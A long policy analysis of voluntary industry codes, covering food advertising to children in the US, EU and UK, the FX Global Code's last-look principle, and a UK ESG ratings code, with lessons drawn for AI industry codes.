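The companies argued that the principles would rule out marketing 88 of the 100 most popular food products, including Cheerios and yogurt, and could become mandatory. House Republicans made a similar complaint. RPC (2011), a policy briefing, objected that the proposal "forces 'voluntary' cooperation". An industry-funded report predicted 75,000 lost jobs, on the assumption that companies would cut a fifth of their food advertising. According to The Fiscal Times' *How Sugar Daddy Lobbyists Killed the War on Obesity* (2012), three marketing professors who reviewed the report for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and a newspaper called its findings false.

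That article, a Reuters investigation, found that more than 50 food and drink groups had spent over $175 million on lobbying since early 2009, more than double the total for the previous three years. Much of this money was spent on lobbying about other subjects, such as soda taxes. The chief executives of several food companies went to the White House in July 2011 to argue for voluntary initiatives.

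Two days after that meeting, the Council sent the agencies an alternative. It had spent a year working with the companies' nutritionists on uniform criteria for ten categories of food, which the companies would apply by the end of 2013. The Council said new dietary guidelines were a key reason for the work, but it had also studied the agencies' tentative standards from December 2009. The government's project therefore probably influenced the criteria, though the companies might have tightened them anyway.

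By October the agencies were planning to retreat on scope.

| | Agencies' draft, April 2011 | Planned revision, October 2011 | Companies' code from 2014 | Companies' code in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 2–17 | 2–11, plus teenagers in schools | Under 12 | Under 13 |
| Children's share of the television audience | 30% (20% for teenagers) | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Packaging | Covered | Brand characters and package design exempt | Not covered | Not covered |
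| Sugar per portion | 13 g added sugar | Undecided | 2–25 g total sugar, depending on the food | Tightened for some foods |
| Sodium per portion | 210 mg, later 140 mg; more for meals | Undecided | 110–740 mg, depending on the food | Tightened for some foods |

More than 28,000 of the 29,000 comments the agencies had received came from letter-writing campaigns in favour of the draft. The hundred or so distinct comments from industry and advocacy groups were divided. The FTC official who described the revisions told Congress that the agency could not ask companies for more than they could "reasonably deliver" if it wanted their cooperation. He said the new scope was substantially similar to the one most of the companies already used.

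Congress stopped the agencies' work in December 2011 with a spending act that barred the FTC from using its funds to complete the report unless the agencies carried out a cost-benefit analysis (May 2011). The agencies said nobody had ever required this for a voluntary guideline and that it would cost far too much. In March 2012 the FTC's chairman said it was "probably time to move on". Congress returned to the subject in its 2014 spending act, according to *Congress on curbing food marketing to kids* (Nestle 2014).

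The companies' criteria helped defeat the government's proposal. A spokesman for Senator Dick Durbin, who led the Senate's negotiations on the FTC's budget, told Reuters that Durbin had accepted the restriction because the industry was moving to regulate itself. This fits the theory that companies use voluntary measures to prevent stricter ones, although the stricter measure in this case was also voluntary.

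### How strict the companies' criteria were

Schermbeck and Powell (2015), in *Nutrition Recommendations and the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative*, tested all 407 products that the Initiative had approved for advertising to children by April 2014. They found that 53% exceeded at least one of the agencies' limits. Of all the products, 32% exceeded the limit for sugar, 23% for saturated fat and 15% for sodium.

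An earlier study of the 2011 list had found 25% of products over the limit for sugar and 33% over the limit for sodium. The companies' products had therefore improved greatly on sodium but not on sugar. The test was a little too strict on sugar because labels did not then distinguish added from natural sugar, although Schermbeck and Powell made allowances for milk, yogurt, fruit and juice. It was also easier to pass in one way, because it ignored the agencies' requirement that products contain something healthy. The list shows only what companies may advertise, and they might advertise their healthier products more or less often than the others.

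The code kept getting stricter after the government's proposal failed. In 2018 its 18 companies agreed to new criteria that would force them to reformulate nearly half of the products they then marketed to children, or stop marketing those to children, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Industry leaders adopt tighter voluntary nutritional standards for advertising to children 12* (2018). Wootan, in *Industry updates nutrition criteria for foods marketed to children*, called this progress but said there was still far to go. Wootan worked for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that had lobbied for the government's proposal.

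The current version is BBB National Programs' *CFBAI Core Principles 8th Edition* (2026). It lets companies use a threshold of 27% for children under 12, slightly stricter than the 30% in the agencies' draft. The Initiative's administrator monitors compliance and can expel a company and report it to regulators.

The threat of a law probably does not explain these later changes, because there was hardly any such threat. Regular reviews may have helped, since the Council had promised to reconsider the criteria whenever the government issued new dietary guidelines. By then the companies had also stopped advertising many of the worst products on children's television, so each further step may have cost them less.

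### The EU Pledge

Eleven food and drink companies launched the EU Pledge in December 2007, when the European Commission preferred self-regulation to a law. Like companies in the United States, they promised to advertise to children under 12 only products that met nutrition criteria, and at first each company could use its own criteria. They later agreed on common criteria, lowered the share of children in an audience at which the restrictions applied, and raised the age limit to 13. Health and consumer groups could criticise the text, but the companies decided what went into it.

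Many of the same companies follow the global policy of the International Food and Beverage Alliance. *Food Advertisement and Marketing Policies Aimed at Reducing Childhood Obesity*, a review of rules in high-income countries, gives the policy's age limit as 13 and its audience share as 35%. The American, European and global texts are very similar, which is convenient for multinational companies but leaves the same gaps in all three.

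### The UK: from industry codes to a law

In the UK, separate bodies write the advertising rules and judge complaints. The Committee of Advertising Practice, which represents advertisers, agencies and media owners, writes the code for print, online and other non-broadcast advertising. A sister committee writes the broadcasting code. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) decides whether an advertisement breaks either code. A levy on advertising pays for the ASA, but most members of its council come from outside the industry.

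The first strict rules on food, however, came from a public body, the broadcasting regulator Ofcom. Between 2007 and 2009 it phased in a ban on television advertisements for food high in fat, salt or sugar during programmes made for children or particularly appealing to under-16s. Ofcom used a government nutrition model to determine which foods the ban covered. In 2017 the industry committee extended similar limits to other media, including websites where under-16s made up more than a quarter of the audience. Even the rules that industry wrote therefore had a higher age limit than the American and European pledges.

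Parliament went further in the Health and Care Act 2022. After several delays, its rules took effect on 5 January 2026. Television channels and UK-regulated on-demand services cannot show advertisements for "less healthy" food and drink before 9 pm, and companies cannot pay for such advertisements online at any time. The ASA handles routine enforcement, and Ofcom is the backstop regulator.

The law also has gaps. It exempts businesses with fewer than 250 employees and does not cover radio or posters. In 2025 the government also delayed the law's start to write an explicit exemption for advertisements that promote a brand without showing an identifiable less healthy product. The industry had pressed for this exemption, and in return advertisers and broadcasters agreed to follow the restrictions voluntarily from October 2025. Companies can influence definitions in a law as well as in a code.

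### Why compliance can be high while exposure hardly changes

*The impact of initiatives to limit the advertising of food* (Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein, 2013) is a systematic review of studies of voluntary codes and laws. Industry-sponsored reports found very high compliance with the voluntary codes, but peer-reviewed studies found that children in several countries still saw a lot of advertising for unhealthy food.

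Both findings can be true because they measure different things. A company complies if it follows the code's definitions, but children also see advertisements that those definitions don't cover. Suppose a cartoon has 100,000 children and 50,000 adults in its audience, while a family talent show has one million children and four million adults. Children make up 67% of the cartoon's audience but only 20% of the talent show's. A code with a 30% threshold for children's share of the audience covers the cartoon but not the talent show, although the talent show reaches ten times as many children.

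American children saw 10 to 13 food advertisements a day on television, according to research cited by Schermbeck and Powell, and only about half of these appeared during children's programmes. If companies halved the unhealthy advertisements in those programmes and changed nothing else, children's total exposure would fall by only about a quarter. If they moved the advertisements to family programmes, it might not fall at all, yet the companies could report full compliance in either case.

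The two sides have argued about this. The Council of Better Business Bureaus cited a study which found that advertising in children's programmes fell between 2004 and 2010 by nearly 70% for candy and about 40% for breakfast cereals. It dismissed research by Yale's Rudd Center because the researchers counted advertisements in all the programmes that children watched. The Council was right that advertisers do not necessarily aim at every child who sees an advertisement, but whether they do probably makes little difference to the child's diet.

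A law can have the same weakness. Ofcom's ban sharply reduced advertising for unhealthy food around children's programmes. But when Adams and colleagues looked at everything children watched, they found that the share of advertising for unhealthy food had not fallen, even though broadcasters had almost universally followed the rules. The 9 pm limit handles this better because it does not depend on the share of children in the audience.

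### What the reviews found

*Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing of foods* (Boyland, McGale and colleagues, 2022) examined 44 observational studies for the World Health Organization. Of the 33 that compared children's exposure with and without a policy, 13 found a clear or possible improvement, six found no effect and 14 had results suggesting that exposure was worse with a policy. Studies of mandatory policies were more likely to find improvements than studies of voluntary ones.

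The definitions seemed to matter too.

| Feature of the policy | Studies that found less exposure |
|---|---|
| Protects only children aged 12 or under | 7 of 25 |
| Also protects older children | 6 of 8 |
| Each company sets its own nutrition criteria | 4 of 14 |
| Uniform criteria for each type of food | 7 of 14 |
| A single nutrition model for all foods | 2 of 3 |

These counts show the direction of each result but not its size, and Boyland and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on exposure as very low. Many studies of voluntary codes also compared companies that had signed with those that had not. Companies that advertise heavily to children have more reason to sign, so they may still advertise more than others even if the code has made them cut back, which makes voluntary codes look less effective than they are.

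One study found that unhealthy food made up a significantly larger share of advertising on television channels popular with children after the EU Pledge. In Chile, children saw significantly less advertising for products high in sugar, salt, fat or calories after a law took effect in 2016. The World Health Organization has recommended mandatory rules since 2023.

### The industry's case

Companies can point to the speed of the American code, which took effect more than two years before the agencies' main target date. The agencies never finished their version. By 2011 the code also covered about three quarters of food advertising to children. A mandatory American rule could have taken much longer, because the First Amendment protects commercial speech and the FTC acknowledged that some forms of regulation might raise constitutional concerns.

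By 2011 the companies had also created or reformulated more than 100 products to meet their own nutrition standards. These changes help children who never see the advertisements. The Council of Better Business Bureaus argued that manufacturers have to reduce sugar and salt gradually, because healthier recipes are no use if children refuse to eat the food. This is a reasonable argument for giving companies time, but it does not justify leaving teenagers or packaging out of the criteria.

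Some independent evidence also points to change. Powell, Harris and Fox (2013) report that companies' spending on marketing food to young people fell by 19.5% after inflation between 2006 and 2009, from $2.1 billion to $1.8 billion. The recession may account for some of the fall, and online advertising costs less than television. Boyland and colleagues found only two usable studies of product reformulation. Neither showed a benefit, but one of them measured cereal prices instead of recipes.

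### Comparison with AI codes

In the early American pledges, as in the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, each company set its own standard. The food companies replaced their separate criteria with shared ones after about five years, while federal agencies were drafting an alternative. The studies of exposure weakly support shared criteria. A convener of an AI code could ask for a date by which companies will agree on common limits, instead of leaving each company's thresholds in place indefinitely.

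A code's definitions can also let AI companies comply without changing what they do. Because the EU AI Code exempts "similarly safe" models from external evaluation, counting the providers that comply would be as misleading as counting compliant food advertisements. A better measure would be the share of all new models that outsiders test, just as total exposure is a better measure for food advertising. Food researchers could calculate exposure from television recordings and labels, but an AI code has to require companies to disclose the equivalent figures.

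## Worked example: codes of conduct in finance

Unlike food companies and online platforms, currency dealers wrote their code just after regulators had caught several of them cheating. Traders at large banks had shared clients' confidential orders in chat rooms and coordinated their trades to move benchmark exchange rates. The Australian central banker Guy Debelle recalled in *FX Global Code* (2019) that the market had lost the public's trust because of front-page scandals and billion-dollar fines.

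The FX Global Code of May 2017 was meant to restore trust in the wholesale foreign exchange (FX) market, where banks, investors and companies trade trillions of dollars' worth of currency a day. The code is voluntary, with 55 principles that create no legal obligations.

### How central banks and dealers drafted the FX Global Code

In May 2015 the governors of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, called for a single global code for foreign exchange and ways to get firms to follow it. A group led by Debelle took on the work (BIS, *Working group to strengthen code of conduct standards and principles*, 2015). The group consisted of central banks from 16 jurisdictions, according to *Establishment of the FX Global Code*, a short history by the Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), which now maintains the code. A second group represented the market.

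| Task | Led by |
|---|---|
| Working group of central banks | Guy Debelle, Reserve Bank of Australia |
| Writing the text | Simon Potter, Federal Reserve Bank of New York |
| Getting firms to follow it | Chris Salmon, Bank of England |
| Market Participants Group, about 40 people | David Puth, chief executive of CLS, which settles currency trades |

The market group included dealers, trading platforms and their customers, such as asset managers and companies. These customers could therefore object to a clause while the group was still writing it. In AI, many of the people who bear the risks are not customers, so a convener cannot get the same balance just by inviting both sides of the market.

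The groups published the code in two phases. The first, in May 2016, covered ethics, information sharing and some aspects of trading, partly because firms wanted guidance on those subjects soonest. Debelle's *Global Code of Conduct for the Foreign Exchange Market* reports that eight regional committees of central banks and market participants unanimously endorsed this first phase. The second phase added electronic trading, governance and risk management. According to the Australian Foreign Exchange Committee's *Joint Statement on the Publication of the FX Global Code* (2017), the committees approved the full text on 24 May 2017. The central banks launched it the next day.

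The drafters received more than 10,000 comments, mostly through the regional committees and trade associations. At the launch, Adrian Boehler of BNP Paribas said the market group had gone through every comment line by line. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Panel Discussion of the FX Global Code* (2017), a transcript of the event, also describes how the drafters tested the code's illustrative examples on working traders. If traders misunderstood an example, the drafters rewrote it, and sometimes found that the principle behind it was the problem. Drafters of AI codes could run a similar test, for instance by asking engineers at several companies what a clause would require of a particular model.

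In *Launch of the FX Global Code*, Debelle (2017) argues for principles instead of detailed rules because "rules are easier to arbitrage than principles" and a prescriptive code discourages people from thinking about what they are doing. The food companies' audience thresholds support the first point, but the history of Principle 17 suggests that firms can exploit a vague principle just as easily.

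### How last look works

Principle 17 covers "last look", a dealer's option to reject a trade after seeing the client's order. Suppose a dealer offers euros at $1.1000 and a client asks to buy €10 million. The dealer waits a fraction of a second and compares its quote with the current price. The dealer rejects the trade only if the price has moved against it under an asymmetric check, but after a large move in either direction under a symmetric one.

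| Price after the wait | Client's cost with a firm quote | With an asymmetric check | With a symmetric check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.1003 | $11,000,000 | Dealer rejects; client pays $11,003,000 elsewhere | Dealer rejects; client pays $11,003,000 elsewhere |
| $1.0997 | $11,000,000 | Dealer accepts at $11,000,000 | Dealer rejects; client pays $10,997,000 elsewhere |
| Average, if both are equally likely | $11,000,000 | $11,001,500 | $11,000,000 |

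The asymmetric check costs the client $1,500 on average. The symmetric check costs nothing on average, but the client doesn't know the final price when placing the order.

Dealers have a reasonable defence of last look itself. They show prices to many clients on many platforms at once, and a client with faster computers can trade on a quote that is already out of date. National Australia Bank argued that without last look, smaller dealers would lose an arms race for speed and leave the market.

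Trading during the wait is harder to defend. The dealer in the example could buy €10 million for itself at $1.1000 as soon as it sees the order. If its buying pushes the price up to $1.1002, it can reject the client and sell the euros for a profit of $2,000, while the client has to pay $2,000 more elsewhere. If the price falls, the dealer can accept the order and hand over the euros it has just bought, without a loss.

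### A compromise over one word

The May 2017 text described such trading as "likely inconsistent with good market practice". FX Markets' *GFXC launches last look review* calls the decision to insert "likely" one of the most controversial in the drafting, which suggests that an earlier version was firmer. Potter said at the launch that the drafters thought the practice would probably not benefit clients on average but could not be sure, especially in strained markets. Boehler said the market group had settled for "one notch less" detail and prescription than some participants wanted.

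On the day of the launch, the new committee opened a consultation on this one clause, asking two questions and allowing almost four months for replies. It received 33 submissions and published them before meeting to decide. The submissions in GFXC (2017) show that the dispute was much more complicated than one between dealers and their clients.

| Position | Who took it |
|---|---|
| End last look altogether | Citadel; DRW and three other trading firms |
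| Delete "likely" or use firmer words | Barclays, HSBC, NatWest Markets, Flow Traders, the Investment Association |
| Make an exception for dealers that only pass trades on | BNP Paribas, Mizuho |
| Avoid a flat ban | Foreign Exchange Professionals Association, some anonymous dealers |

Most of those who wanted stronger language were banks, perhaps because many had already stopped the practice. Barclays said publicly that it did not use clients' requests in this way before accepting them, and National Australia Bank had designed its systems to prevent it. A strict clause would require little change from these banks but would restrain rivals that still did it. Barclays also had a legal reason for caution, because New York's financial regulator had fined it $150 million in November 2015 over last look. Firms that wanted to abolish last look had commercial motives too. LMAX Exchange, which found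 it very hard to support a code that allowed last look, runs a trading platform with firm prices.

Counting submissions would have been misleading here. In its own submission, HSBC asked to delete the word "likely", and its Chinese subsidiary made the same request in the Chinese committee's submission. That committee had heard from 14 institutions but counted as one respondent.

The best argument against a ban came from an anonymous dealer, who said that clients should be free to compare two kinds of service. If a dealer that trades during the wait fills an order with probability p at price q, and the client otherwise has to pay r, the client's expected price is

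p × q + (1 − p) × r.

Suppose this dealer can offer $1.09995 instead of $1.1000 because it takes less risk, and a rejected client pays $1.1003. If the dealer fills 90% of orders, the expected price is $1.099985, which saves the client $150 on €10 million compared with a dealer that always trades at $1.1000. At 80%, the expected price is $1.10002, and the client pays $200 more. Trading during the wait can therefore help clients, but only if the dealer fills enough orders.

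Clients rarely have the figures to work this out. On anonymous platforms, they don't know which dealer they are trading with. An anonymous respondent, who signed as "Jane Doe" and argued from asset managers' point of view, estimated that detecting the practice would cost each asset manager several million dollars a year. The practice probably cost each one less than a million, so putting up with it was cheaper.

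The dealer also wanted opponents of the practice to prove statistically that it harmed clients, but the committee effectively put the burden of proof on dealers. In its December response paper, GFXC (2017) noted that many firms could not show whether their trading during the wait benefited clients, and concluded that stronger language was justified. About two thirds of respondents had also called the practice inconsistent with good market practice.

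### What changed in Principle 17, and what did not

The revised principle says that firms "should not" trade on a client's request during the wait, which includes changing prices on electronic platforms as well as hedging. Dealers that only pass trades on are exempt if they take no market risk, pass everything they buy on to the client and disclose the arrangement.

| Version | Trading during the wait | Score |
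|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | "likely inconsistent with good market practice" | 0 |
| December 2017 | "should not", with one exception | 2 (UT) |
| July 2021 | Unchanged; separate guidance on delays | 2 (UT) |
| December 2024 | Unchanged | 2 (UT) |

The revision gained one point on the six-question scale for removing the qualifier and another for listing what the clause covers. It gained none for its verb, because the whole code uses "should". Clients still can't see whether a dealer follows the clause.

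The exception also has a gap, because a dealer has to pass on the full amount it bought but not necessarily the price it paid. If it buys the €10 million at $1.0998 and charges the client $1.1000, it keeps $2,000 without taking any risk. Several respondents had asked for dealers to pass on such savings, but the committee postponed the question.

Last look drew more comments than any other subject when the committee surveyed the market in 2019. In response, GFXC's *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021) gave guidance that any delay beyond the time needed for the checks is "contrary to Principle 17". It also recommends that dealers disclose the minimum and maximum delay and whether their price check is symmetric. The principle's text did not change, and the guidance is not part of the Code, so a firm could sign the Code and dispute the guidance. Lambert, a trade journalist,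 wrote in *Has the FX Market Finally Solved Last Look?* (2021) that firms would inevitably interpret the guidance differently.

Lambert (2021) reports in *The Last Look…* that Debelle repeated the point about delays at a conference in September 2021. Two months later, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said publicly that additional waiting time was not consistent with the Code, backing an interpretation that the committee had left out of the text.

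The latest review changed five principles, including those on settlement risk and the use of clients' data, but not Principle 17. GFXC's *Outcomes of the Three-Year Review of the FX Global Code* (2025) explains that the committee chose a limited review because participants largely thought the Code fit for purpose. The committee's two vice-chairs, from NatWest Markets and the Australian investment manager QIC, led the working groups. Market participants therefore had a larger role in leading the revision than they had in 2017, although a central banker still chaired the committee.

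### Adherence through counterparties' demands

Currency markets had codes before 2017. Debelle (2017), in *The FX Global Code of Conduct*, complains that firms sometimes ignored them, "wilfully or otherwise". While writing the new code, the central banks therefore also planned how to get firms to follow it.

A firm adopts the Code by signing a Statement of Commitment, which it can publish on a register. This lets a client ask why one bank has signed and another hasn't. According to BIS's *Central bank Governors welcome global code of conduct for currency markets*, the central banks would follow the Code themselves and expect their regular trading partners to do so, unless this interfered with their policy work. Debelle said Australia's central bank would go further and stop dealing with firms that did not commit.

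Central banks also controlled which firms joined the regional committees, where members have regular contact with officials and influence over later versions of the Code. According to *Global Code of Conduct*, a presentation at the European Central Bank (Hutter, 2017), the statement is part of the joining process for new members of the bank's own currency group.

These demands can give a voluntary code consequences without a law. A bank that refuses to sign may lose a valuable customer and its place on a committee. The method works best on large dealers, since a small investment fund may never trade with a central bank. Governments could use it for AI by buying models only from companies that have signed a code. Similarly, the self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would be stronger if large customers insisted on membership. But a government that depends on one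 company's model may be unwilling to stop buying it, whereas a central bank can usually find another dealer.

Regulators gave the Code some legal weight. In 2017, Australia's securities regulator referred to it in undertakings accepted from the banks Westpac and ANZ over their currency businesses. The FCA went further and formally recognised the Code. *FCA Backs No Additional Hold Time for FX Last Look* (Lambert, 2021) explains that following a recognised code tends to show that a person under the FCA's conduct regime has met proper standards in markets the FCA does not regulate. This gives individual managers a personal reason to care about a code their employer signed voluntarily.

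### How many firms signed, and did they behave better?

By mid-2024, firms had published 1,315 statements, but GFXC (2024) counted only 24 new adherents in the first half of that year. The total was 1,328 in December. GFXC (2025) warns that this total may include some firms twice because they appear on more than one register. A global bank and a small fund also count equally, so the total does not show the signatories' share of trading.

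Some of the statements may also be out of date, because a firm that signed in 2018 and has done nothing since still appears in the total. When the Code changes, the committee only encourages firms to consider renewing their statements, and it allows affected firms about a year to adjust.

The evidence on conduct is much weaker. In Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Risk, Transparency in Focus for Global FX Code Review* (2024), the committee's chair, Gerardo García of the Bank of Mexico, says the Code has helped inhibit the kinds of manipulation seen in earlier scandals. García may be right, but fines, lawsuits and closer supervision by the banks themselves would also have inhibited manipulation, and many firms had already changed their rules before the Code existed.

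Researchers could directly measure at least one kind of conduct, which is how long dealers hold orders before accepting or rejecting them. In its 2017 submission, LMAX analysed a year of trades from before the Code. One bank took at least 81 milliseconds to accept or reject ordinary orders, but only two or three to return orders with errors, so LMAX inferred that the bank was deliberately holding orders for about 80 milliseconds. LMAX had an interest in making its competitors look bad, but anyone with similar data could check the result. Repeating the analysis for the same dealers after 2017 and after 2021 would show whether the waits became shorter. Explaining any change would also require a comparison with firms that had not signed the Code.

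### An industry-led code for ESG ratings

British regulators took a more distant role in a code for companies that rate businesses on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Investors use these ratings to choose shares, but raters often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) found an average correlation of only 0.54 between the scores of six raters.

The FCA convened a working group in late 2022 and then acted as an observer. The four co-chairs were M&G, an asset manager that buys ratings; Moody's and the London Stock Exchange Group, which sell ratings or data; and the law firm Slaughter and May. The group's members included investors, raters and rated companies. Two industry bodies, the International Capital Market Association and the International Regulatory Strategy Group, provided the secretariat. The group published a draft in July 2023, took comments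 for three months and issued the final code in December.

| | FX Global Code | ESG ratings code |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | Central banks, through the BIS | FCA |
| Leaders of the drafting | Central bankers, with a market group | Two sellers, one buyer and a law firm |
| Time from mandate to final text | Two years | About a year |
| Starting point | Existing codes for currency trading | Recommendations by international securities regulators |
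| Pressure on firms | Scandals, fines and central banks' demands as customers | The prospect of regulation |
| What followed | Regular revisions | A law |

The British ESG code has six principles, on governance, quality, conflicts of interest, transparency, confidentiality and dealings with rated companies. In the group's source text, international regulators had written that raters "could consider" various steps, and the group strengthened this to "should". But it asked for "adequate" disclosure of methods and let each rater choose its own. The code can help an investor find out why two raters disagree about a company, without making them agree more often.

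Industry leadership is only partly to blame for this. The regulators did not recommend a common method either, and there are good reasons to let raters measure different things. The buyers in the group also had some reason to want better disclosure. Still, the group had little incentive to propose anything that would have made a large rater change its product.

In spring 2023, while the group was still drafting the code, the Treasury consulted on regulating ESG ratings. Parliament later approved an order requiring providers to get the FCA's authorisation under a regime due to start in June 2028. The EU's own regulation has applied since July 2026. Unlike the food companies' criteria, which had helped to prevent government guidelines, the voluntary code did not prevent a law. It gave investors some disclosure several years before the law would, and gave the FCA a text that firms had already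 tried.

### What central banks contributed beyond the fear of prosecution

Fear of prosecution can explain why banks wanted a code. It might also explain why some wanted strict wording, since a clear rule protects a bank from its own traders. After the scandals, even a code written by the banks alone would probably have banned the worst abuses.

But fear also made some firms too cautious. Debelle said in March 2017 that firms seemed to be withholding even legitimate market information because they did not know what they could share, and that this could harm the market. Prosecutors punish past conduct case by case and rarely tell firms what is allowed. The central banks could bring firms from 16 jurisdictions together to agree on what should be allowed, which no single country's prosecutor could have done.

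Principle 17 is a small test of what the procedure added. Its wording became much firmer between May and December 2017, although the scandals were equally well known at both dates and no new law on last look appeared in between. The main change was that the committee had asked a narrow question, published the answers and given reasons for its decision. New lawsuits may have had some influence, since a broker sued six banks over last look that July. But the consultation is the more likely cause, given the arguments for stricter wording in the submissions.

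The central banks did not end last look, although some of the fastest trading firms asked them to. The committee treated that question as outside the scope of its consultation. In the signing model, the central banks would be drafters who strengthen a text as far as the large dealers will follow. Their sponsorship alone was not enough to make firms follow a code, because firms had ignored some earlier codes that committees of the same kind endorsed. The new code arrived together with fines, public registers and the demands central banks made as customers, so its record can't show how well any one of these would have worked alone.
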